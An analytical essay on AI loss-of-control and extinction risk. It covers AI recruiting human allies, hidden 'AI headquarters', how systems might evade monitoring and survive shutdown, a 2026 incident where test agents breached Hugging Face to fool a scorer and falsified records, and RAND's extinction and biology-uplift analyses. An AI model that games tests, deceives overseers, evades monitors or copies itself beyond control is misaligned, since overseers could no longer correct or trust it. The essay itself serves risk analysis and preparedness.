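A system without a body would need people to sign leases, receive deliveries and repair machines. If it had money, it could hire contractors for ordinary jobs like these, and most of the contractors would not have to know whom they were working for. Persuasion becomes important when the work is plainly criminal or dangerous.

Research on AI persuasion mostly measures changes in people's attitudes, a milder effect than recruiting them as helpers. In large studies by the AI Security Institute, people reported their political attitudes before and after a conversation with a model. Larger models changed attitudes more, but training a model specifically to persuade had a greater effect than making it bigger. Small open models trained this way were about as persuasive as much larger ones. The most persuasive methods also tended to make models less accurate. In a separate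 experiment, however, people who researched political issues with AI were no more misinformed afterwards than people who searched the internet themselves.

Uuk and colleagues judged it only "weakly plausible" that models have dangerous powers of persuasion. The two studies they assessed found that models outperformed the comparison groups, but one used a narrow sample of people and the other tested cooperative subjects under time pressure. Someone can shift a few points on a political question without consequence, but helping an AI cause serious harm risks prison, and a person asked to do so has time to reconsider and can ask a friend for advice.

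An AI agent could recruit helpers without persuading the average person. If it approached a million people and one in 100,000 knowingly agreed to help, it would have ten helpers. But if one in 1,000 reported the approach, there would also be 1,000 reports. Mass recruitment would therefore be a poor strategy for an agent that had to stay hidden.

Long relationships might work better, but short experiments cannot measure their effect. In the institute's survey of 2,028 people in Britain, a third had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, and 4 per cent did so daily. When one companion service went down, some users described anxiety, depression and disrupted sleep. An agent that people already trusted could choose whom to ask for help and when. No one knows whether such attachment would lead people to commit serious crimes.

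One real attempt at manipulation has come to light. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* reports that the AI Security Institute acknowledged its test design had encouraged the behaviour, though nobody had specifically told the agents to do this. The case shows that current agents will sometimes try to manipulate strangers, and that one sceptical person can easily defeat them.

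### The "AI headquarters"

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky imagined AI systems combining these resources to set up an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers, build equipment and make plans, safe from shutdown. They might recruit people through deception, threats or promises of good treatment after a takeover. Those people would rent the servers and buy the land, so the headquarters would officially belong to humans and the authorities might not recognise the danger.

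Identity checks are a weak defence against an AI with a human ally, because they establish that a customer is a real person, and the ally would be one. Payment controls are somewhat stronger, since a bank can ask where the money came from and freeze the account. Cryptocurrency gets around some of these controls, but landlords and electricity companies usually want to be paid in ordinary currency. An ally with a genuine business and a plausible source of income could probably pass both kinds of check, at least while the operation was small.

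The size of the operation is the greater difficulty. Sixteen H100s could run hundreds of AI workers, and renting them would attract little attention. On the same assumptions, a million workers would need between 24,000 and 150,000 H100s and cost between $500 million and $5 billion a year. The chips alone would draw roughly 17 to 100 megawatts. Karnofsky suggested that a huge population of AIs could fit into a relatively small space, perhaps underground. The chips might fit, but somebody would still have to supply the electricity and remove the heat.

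The systems could divide themselves among many smaller sites, as Karnofsky also proposed. If a thousand sites each ran a thousand workers, each site would need only 24 to 150 chips. But the systems would also need a thousand leases and many allies, any of whom might reveal the operation. Better chips and more efficient models will reduce the number of chips needed by 2031, so hardware that supports hundreds of workers today may support many thousands then.

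A few companies control most of the large concentrations of chips, so it would be hard for an outsider to assemble a rival supply unnoticed, particularly as export rules already restrict some sales. But this would help a system that was already working inside one of those companies. In Karnofsky's other version of the headquarters, the AI systems exploit security holes in the company's servers and make it look as if they are all doing the company's work. They would not have to earn, rent or steal anything, as long as the people who run the servers did not notice what the chips were doing.

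## Avoiding detection and shutdown

A system that had secretly taken over some of its owner's chips would lose them as soon as somebody noticed and cut it off. How long it would have to prevent that depends on its plan. It might need to manage any of three feats, each much harder than the one before:

- escape one team's notice for days
- survive the response of the company that runs it
- survive a coordinated response by governments for months

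If monitors have a 5 per cent chance of catching a system each day, it has a 57 per cent chance of lasting 11 days but only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting six months. To have an even chance of lasting six months, it would have to keep the daily risk below 0.4 per cent. These figures are based on a constant daily risk, so they overstate the monitors' chances, because a system that has gone unnoticed for a month may be doing something they don't look for. But the second and third feats begin when people already know about the system and are trying to remove it.

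### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, after the controls meant to isolate them from the internet failed. News reports differ on the dates. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal system, which becomes a message board |
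| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through that system; around this time, an internal team sees some of the activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders discover that agents have taken control of the internal system, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
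| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by unidentified AI agents |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Some of its training had rewarded it for getting around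 restrictions.

Three outside researchers examined the episode at OpenAI's invitation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. These figures are approximate because the researchers spent only six days at the company and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. Cotra, quoted by Defense One (2026), called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier ones.

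Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI (2026) had at first said that the agents wanted the test's solutions. But within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got it. In OpenAI's version of the test, the scorer made no such check, so the effort gained them nothing.

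The agents coordinated much better than those in Vaid's experiments, where cheating spread without any common plan. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would inform the group. This is the best evidence so far for the teamwork that Karnofsky assumed. But the coordination lasted only a few days, and the agents had an unusually simple reason to cooperate because they all faced the same scorer. Some agents refused to take part, and at least one acted to stop a transfer of private data, but the attack went ahead without them.

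### How the agents went unnoticed

The agents left plenty of evidence. They set off an alert and, a week later, caused an outage in July. OpenAI's staff saw parts of what was happening in May, June and early July, but its incident responders did not understand what the message board was for. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* highlights the decision of 27 June, when staff had already linked the suspicious activity to a particular test and could have ended it.

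Hugging Face detected the attack first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI tool that sifts its security alerts connected several weak signals. The company then removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no tampering with the models and datasets it publishes, but it did not know whose agents had attacked it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of its own agents' role until a week after the attack.

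The attack was mostly over by then. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, but could not establish why. So nobody knows how far the agents would have got if all the runs had continued.

Some agents did try to disguise what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw affected the records its graders and monitors use, and that it saw little sign of agents trying to deceive human reviewers. The agents were hiding from an automatic scorer. A system trying to hide from people would presumably have been less conspicuous, and OpenAI took days to notice even these agents, which made little effort to avoid detection.

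The incident demonstrates the first of the three feats but not the second. Once OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, the agents had no way to continue, because their model was still running on OpenAI's computers. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down everything that used that family of models. Six days later they found one more version and shut it down too. A company searching its own machines for its own model can therefore miss a copy, though nothing suggests that this one was evading detection.

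### A task pursued too far, or a loss of control

OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. The agents worked without the standard instructions, the filters for dangerous requests or the automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses for customers. In later experiments, which it calls preliminary, OpenAI found that its production settings could cut the rate of attacks by a model on infrastructure outside its task by a factor of more than 100.

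That is a large reduction, but the number of agents matters as much as the rate. If 2 per cent of agents misbehaved under test conditions and a hundredth as many did under production settings, 200 in a million would still misbehave in production. Most customers don't give their agents impossible tasks and huge amounts of time, which should lower the number further. But anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the safeguards.

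Experts disagreed about what to call the incident. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said that the system had "not gone rogue" but had cheated to do what its operators asked. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's inquiry told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI had intended, but did not mean that the model had malicious goals. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that no human had directed the agents' dangerous actions.

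The evidence supports Woodward's reading of the agents' aim, which was to pass a test. The other reading is about who was in charge of the agents, and for several days nobody was. OpenAI lost control in the everyday sense, but not in the stricter sense of Bengio's international report, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. It regained control within days, though it had to rebuild its research system and delay training runs, and was embarrassed by the incident.

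The agent broke into another company only to pass a test, but the same skills could serve a more harmful purpose. The incident also shows that a dull objective can lead to dangerous actions. However, an agent whose only goal is to pass a test has no reason to continue once the test is over, whereas a system trying to take over would have to keep going for months.

### Other incidents and a faster switch

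OpenAI has since disclosed many smaller cases. It disclosed six in September, the first batch under a new reporting framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). According to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, these involved unreleased models that hid errors, misused credentials or moved files online. Four more cases, disclosed in October, involved financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the four as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

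Outsiders found other cases. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported one set of findings in September. Another group documented more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had reportedly made to a German-language coding forum since mid-May. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI had known for weeks and chosen not to publish the case because it resembled others it had already shared. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models broke into real systems during testing.

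None of these incidents goes beyond the first feat, but they show that what happened in July was not isolated, and that weeks or months can pass before a company discovers what its agents did or tells anyone. These are only the incidents that were discovered, so we can't infer from them how many remain undiscovered.

OpenAI has tried to shorten the delay. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out new safeguards, including a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system covers all research work in which models produce output. It should keep working when other systems fail, and if it goes down itself, the models stop too, so an agent could not keep running simply by disabling it.

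The 35 seconds start when somebody decides to intervene. In July, the alert that exposed the agents came eleven and a half days after they first reached the internet following the rebuild. OpenAI began to stop the tests five and a half hours after the alert, and by then the agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. An instant switch would have prevented that access, but not the attack on Hugging Face.

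Better monitoring would help more. OpenAI now uses AI monitors to read the reasoning its models write as they work, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying result. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI says these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate in hindsight, knowing what the monitors had to find. The method also depends on models continuing to write down what they are really doing. In July they did so very freely, even when planning to deceive the scorer, but a model that learned to leave its plans out of its written reasoning would be much harder to catch.

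### Whether systems can yet cause a loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. The capabilities it lists include evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and preventing people from taking countermeasures.

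The summer's events weaken the first part of that finding. In July, agents evaded oversight for days, though OpenAI's weak monitoring made this much easier. They also sustained a joint, multi-stage project, which is more than most experts would have expected in February, but it lasted only a few days and was hardly a long-term plan. They did nothing effective to prevent countermeasures. Hugging Face removed them from its systems, and OpenAI ended their runs.

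So the report's conclusion still held at the end of 2026, though by a smaller margin. An agent can escape detection because people are careless, but to avoid shutdown once they are looking for it, it needs a copy of itself, or of another model it can use, on hardware that its owner does not control. Current agents still lack this capability. However, they can make such copies of small and mid-sized models in tests against weak defences, so the gap may close within five years.

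### Just switch it off

Many people object that computers have off switches, which is a good objection while a system runs in one place. OpenAI's agents ran in one place throughout, and shutting them down worked when OpenAI finally did it. But OpenAI could also have shut them down on 27 June. Doing so would have interrupted one test, and the staff on call still decided against it because they did not understand what they were seeing. A government asked to close data centres because of an ambiguous alert would face a far more expensive decision with less information.

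If an AI system had copied itself onto many machines, a government's options would depend mainly on the size of the copies. A large model needs a group of powerful linked chips, and a few companies own most of these chips. Officials could order the companies to identify unexplained computing work, suspend suspicious customers and, if necessary, cut off whole data centers. The system could hide behind human allies and legitimate businesses, but investigators would have a limited number of sites to search, and each would have an owner, an address and electricity records they could check.

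Small models are harder to remove because they can run on far more machines. If responders remove a fraction *p* of the running copies each month and each remaining copy makes *g* new ones, the population multiplies each month by

(1 − *p*)(1 + *g*).

If responders remove 90 per cent of copies each month, each surviving copy must make more than nine new ones for the population to grow. If each makes only four, the population halves every month. A system that started with 1,000 copies would still take about ten months to fall to one, even though governments were removing copies faster than it could replace them.

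Ordinary malicious software has already lasted much longer than that. The Conficker worm began infecting Windows computers in late 2008 and reached millions of them. A coalition of companies and researchers blocked the channels its makers could have used to send it commands, but could not get every owner to remove it, so it stayed on many machines for years, though by then it did little harm. Copies of a rogue AI might similarly survive on scattered machines but be cut off from one another, short of computing power and unable to carry out a large plan. Copies stored on unpowered disks could last even longer, but somebody would have to start them again.

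If targeted measures failed, governments could consider much more drastic ones. Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction, examined three in another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). Governments could release specialised AI to hunt the rogue system across the world's networks, shut down the internet, or detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics over a huge area. Vermeer found serious limits and risks in all three.

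AI built to break into computers and delete things could do great damage by mistake, and its makers might also lose control of it. Shutting down the internet would require many countries to agree, because it consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks with no single off switch. A shutdown would stop copies of a rogue AI from coordinating or earning money, but copies already running would continue, and the people hunting them would lose their own communications. The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion would wreck the power grid that hospitals and water pumps need, so a government that used one could easily kill more people than the AI had. A data centre with shielding and its own generators might keep running.

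Even a much smaller interruption can disrupt essential services. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which Microsoft estimated was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. That fault had a known remedy, but a deliberate shutdown would affect far more machines, and nobody could say when it would be safe to turn them back on.

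Shutting down the internet could be rational even if it did great harm. If it did a thousandth as much harm as the catastrophe it would prevent, it would be worth ordering whenever the probability of catastrophe exceeded 0.1 per cent. But warnings that implied such a low probability would come often, nearly all of them would be false, and no government could shut down the internet several times a year. Officials would therefore wait for better evidence, and a system that could keep the evidence ambiguous would gain time without having to hide completely.

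Preparation can reduce both the cost and the delay. A 2025 RAND study by Somani and colleagues, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, called for agreed ways of detecting such incidents, clear rules on when to raise the alarm, and containment measures worked out beforehand. The events of July support all three. For about a day, the two companies investigated the same group of agents without knowing it, until OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and got in touch. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards unexpectedly blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own machines instead, and recommends that other defenders have one ready.

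No AI system of late 2026 could have kept a large operation running for months against governments that knew of the danger and were willing to pay for a response. A near-future system might do so by running small models on plenty of poorly defended hardware, although its copies would probably be too weak and scattered to achieve much. It would have a better chance if people depended on it too heavily to turn it off. Shutting down AI systems on suspicion becomes more disruptive as hospitals, banks and power companies rely on them more, and by 2031 a widely used system might be best protected from shutdown by operating openly.

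## Whether AI could kill everyone

A system that nobody could switch off would still need a way to do decisive harm, and the most extreme such harm is killing every human being. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published in May 2025, is the most direct attempt to find out whether an AI could do this.

### What RAND tried to refute

The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". They reasoned that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for an AI to kill them all with any tool it might have. They then tried to disprove this by working out in detail how an AI might kill everyone.

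Forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10 per cent. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that the team did not estimate a probability because they doubted that such figures help anyone make policy or reduce the risk. They instead examined nuclear war, disease and climate change as mechanisms. In an earlier assessment for the US Department of Homeland Security, RAND (2024) had listed AI as a separate hazard alongside these three. The 2025 study treats AI as something that might trigger or worsen the other three.

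The study counted only literal extinction, so a disaster that ended civilisation and killed nearly everyone would not have refuted its hypothesis. It is therefore useful for assessing whether AI could cause extinction, but provides almost no evidence about other catastrophic outcomes.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) presents the result as reassuring, saying that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. But of the three cases, the RAND team dismissed one, could not rule out another, and thought the third might refute their hypothesis.

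### Nuclear weapons

RAND expected some people to survive even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries possess. People are too dispersed for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. The world has about 48 million square kilometres of agricultural land, so each warhead would have to ruin about 4,000 square kilometres. The fires would put soot into the atmosphere and cool the planet, but even with the worst choice of targets they would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

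A full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia would still be the worst disaster in history. Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that it could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine, leaving about 3 billion alive.

This route is limited by the number of weapons and the damage each can do. A more capable AI might gain access to the weapons more easily, but even if it gained access to all of them, some people would survive. Building many more warheads would take factories, scarce materials and years, however good the AI's plan was.

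### Disease and the last survivors

RAND took disease more seriously. It spreads by itself, so an attacker would not have to manufacture enough pathogen to infect 8 billion people directly. The team judged that lethality close to 100 per cent was probably achievable in principle, and that an AI might be able to spread an outbreak worldwide very quickly.

But even an extraordinarily lethal disease leaves many people alive. If it killed 99.99 per cent of humanity, more than 800,000 people would survive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. That figure also assumes that everyone catches the disease. If *N* is the world's population, *a* the share of people the disease reaches and *f* the share of those it kills, then

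survivors = *N* × (1 − *a* × *f*).

With a population of 8.2 billion, this gives:

| Share killed of those infected | Everyone infected | 99.9% infected | 99% infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million | 827 million | 894 million |
| 99% | 82 million | 90 million | 163 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | 9 million | 83 million |
| 100% | 0 | 8 million | 82 million |

Making an extremely lethal disease deadlier barely reduces the number of survivors, because most of them are people who never caught it. A disease that killed everyone it infected but never reached one person in a hundred would leave about 82 million people alive. To reduce humanity to 4,000 people, an attacker would have to kill all but one person in every two million.

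Who survives also matters. People who happen to resist a disease would be scattered at random. At 99.99 per cent lethality, a city of a million would have about 100 survivors and most villages would have none, so many might never find one another. People who avoid infection by cutting themselves off would survive as whole communities, with their children, tools and skills.

RAND considered these isolated communities the main obstacle. Many people would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and the AI would then have to find them and kill them some other way. Suppose 1,000 such groups remained and the AI had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average, ten would survive. To have even a 50 per cent chance of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.93 per cent chance of destroying each one.

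An AI that attacked with a disease would also be short of time. As the outbreak spread, the people who run power stations and data centres would die or stay at home. According to the RAND report, as quoted by The Sociable, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The Existential Risk Observatory objects that an AI already in control of the world could take as long as it liked. The main constraint is therefore reaching the survivors, followed closely by time. Better AI could help with the science and planning of an attack, but searching for survivors would need capable robots or loyal human helpers, and a power supply that outlasted the workforce. It is much less certain that these will exist by 2031. The RAND team could not determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk, and would not rule it out.

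RAND also noted that a capable attacker might combine methods, so no single method would have to be nearly perfect. If three independent methods each killed 99 per cent of the people still alive, only about 8,200 would survive. But the methods would not be independent, because remote communities are hard to reach by almost any means. If one person in a thousand lived beyond the reach of all three, about 8 million people would survive even if the methods killed everyone else.

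### Heating the planet

Isolation would not protect anyone if the whole planet became too hot to live on. RAND did not think ordinary climate change could kill everyone, even if an AI accelerated it, because people would move, to the poles if necessary. However, industry can make greenhouse gases that are far more potent than carbon dioxide and last in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would leave nowhere habitable. The RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of its hypothesis, but says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

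The constraints here are production and secrecy. To make 300 million tonnes of the gas over 20 years, an AI would have to produce 15 million tonnes a year. In 2018, atmospheric scientists detected emissions of about 13,000 tonnes a year of a banned industrial gas, less than a thousandth of that amount, and a year later researchers traced much of it to eastern China. Even if the AI stored its gas and released it all at the end, it would have to hide the factories, their supplies and the storage sites from workers, inspectors and satellites for two decades. After the release, the oceans would delay part of the warming, and governments would have time to try to cool the planet.

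A better AI could run such a scheme more cleverly, but it would still need the same tonnage. An AI that openly managed much of the world's chemical industry would have an easier task, but no system is close to that position. This is therefore the least practical of the three routes over five years, though it comes closest to guaranteeing extinction.

Vermeer stresses that none of the three could happen by accident.

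### How much AI helps with biology

Disease is the only one of the three for which lack of knowledge has long been part of the barrier, and knowledge is what AI supplies most readily. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much AI helps people doing biology.

Early experiments found little evidence that language models help people plan biological attacks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants in which GPT-4 improved accuracy slightly at most, compared with the internet alone. In a RAND exercise, teams planned attacks with and without a language model, and the viability of their plans did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The models in those experiments are now far out of date.

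Later models help novices much more, at least on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments difficult problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. People who could use several leading models of mid-2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI scored higher than experts without it on three of the four sets of questions that experts had also answered.

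The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may understate what they know. The participants also knew whether they had AI, which could have affected how hard they tried. But the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the models' best answers. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

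Laboratory work produced a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far, which the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety filters off. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together model how scientists produce a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

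Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. With AI, 69 per cent of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent without it, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. They later pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Some benefit is therefore likely, but a fourfold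 benefit like the one in the computer-based study is unlikely.

One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily get from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND found that bad advice also contributed. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined a task that began with a design problem solvable entirely on a computer. According to the original records, 56 of the 60 people with AI who got as far as requesting materials had chosen correctly. Only 12 finished the task, so lack of practical skill seemed to have stopped the rest.

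The participants' notebooks show that 27 people used the wrong materials in their final attempts and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41 per cent) did. If the other 31 had received good advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have finished instead of 12. This is probably an overestimate, because the people who caught the models' mistakes may also have been more careful in the laboratory. However, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. A repeat of the trial with current models could well find a larger effect, but nobody has published one.

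In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that inexperience never did much to prevent misuse, because the simplest kinds need only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard. But 71 of the 76 failed to complete the central tasks, even though the organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials.

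Trained people may gain more from AI than novices because they can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers, but there is less evidence about them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that only Anthropic has run uplift trials with experts, and that outsiders cannot replicate them. In April 2026 Anthropic published a trial in which participants wrote a virology protocol. *Section 2*, an online summary of the results, reports that participants who used Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those who used an earlier model, and that nobody produced a complete protocol. Another summary, *Claude Mythos Preview*, gives an average of 11.6 for people with only the internet. Those who used Mythos Preview therefore made fewer than half as many critical errors as people with only the internet, but a single critical error may be enough to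 make a protocol fail.

Anthropic has become more worried in its own assessments. It sets a lower threshold for models that could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and a higher one for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion in September, again with some uncertainty. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review, urged the company to develop new tests with third parties, run larger human trials and conduct independent risk assessments.

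Other results from late 2026 are less alarming. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either Beam or another model, Kimi K3. The developers concluded that neither gave material help, but the trial was small and compared the models only with each other. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also warns that models may detect that they are being tested and perform worse than they could. This would make them look safer than they are in any such trial.

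A weapon capable of causing extinction would have to be new, because no known disease both kills nearly everyone it infects and spreads to nearly everyone. Creating one would take original research, with experiments that fail and have to be redesigned. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested the judgement this requires by giving AI agents the records of real laboratory projects up to a decision and asking what to do next. The best two agents met about 41 per cent of the criteria, which were based on what the scientists had decided. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often helped, so they seem to have the knowledge but not the judgement to apply it. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports a similar pattern among working scientists, who use AI heavily but get less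 help from it in the laboratory.

Researchers have used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. The blogger eukaryote argues in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026) that the designs were hardly new, because the model had trained on close relatives of the virus it was asked to produce. If so, the work is poor evidence that AI can yet invent something unlike anything in nature.

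The uplift studies are therefore better evidence about catastrophe than about extinction. If AI makes each attacker 1.4 times as likely to succeed, more attacks will succeed, and some could kill enormous numbers of people, but the worst possible attack would be no worse. It would become worse if AI replaced the rare experts, which is the threshold Anthropic is now least sure about. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the company's general-access model has strong biology safeguards and that biomedical organisations must apply for the version with fewer. These controls restrict customers, but they would do less against a person with an equally capable open-weight model, or against a system that misbehaved inside its developer's laboratory.

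### Power, water and food

An AI might instead attack the infrastructure that keeps people alive. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists crippled infrastructure among the outcomes that people in the public debate fear most. Current AI systems are better suited to this kind of attack than to a biological one, because they are already good at breaking into computers and much of the work is digital.

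Cyberattacks on infrastructure have done limited damage so far. In December 2015, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours by operating the equipment by hand. In 2021, criminals caused the shutdown of a major American fuel pipeline for nearly a week and halted plants belonging to the world's largest meat company for a few days. When hackers disabled a controller at a Pennsylvania water utility in 2023, the staff switched to manual operation. AI could make such attacks more frequent and allow many at once. To cause a collapse, though, it would have to keep systems down while millions of people worked to repair them.

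Hurricane Maria destroyed most of Puerto Rico's power grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited about eleven months for power. Researchers at George Washington University attributed nearly 3,000 deaths to the storm and its aftermath, or about one in every 1,100 people on the island. Puerto Rico received outside help throughout, but nobody could send help in a worldwide failure. Cities need pumps for water and lorries for food, so if both stopped everywhere for months, billions of people could die.

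Even that would not kill everyone. Roughly 700 million people already live without electricity, and farms smaller than two hectares grow about a third of the world's food. Many of these farmers depend on bought seed, fertiliser or fuel, and harvests would fall, but some could feed themselves without these supplies. As the population fell, each survivor would have more land, tools and stored goods, so hunger would ease, whereas a disease can keep killing as long as it finds new people to infect. An AI that shut down the world's power grids would also cut off its own electricity unless it had a separate supply.

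RAND warned that a small surviving population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that some cataclysms in the distant past might have wiped out humans if they had happened today. But such disasters are typically millions of years apart, which would give survivors a long time to rebuild. Over the following centuries, the more serious danger is that they might fail to rebuild.

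### Routes that nobody has named

RAND examined only three routes, all already known. A critic can reasonably object that a capable AI might find a fourth. In 1930 nobody could have described an atomic bomb, because nobody had discovered nuclear fission. Scientists discovered it at the end of 1938 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The known ways to kill everyone therefore may not be the only ones, and a new one could appear within a few years.

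But turning the idea for the atomic bomb into a weapon took a project that employed about 130,000 people at its peak, had its own factories, and had the full support of a government at war. An AI using a fourth route would also have to turn a design into a working weapon, and that weapon would have to reach people on remote islands. Whatever method the AI used, missing one person in a thousand would leave about 8 million alive.

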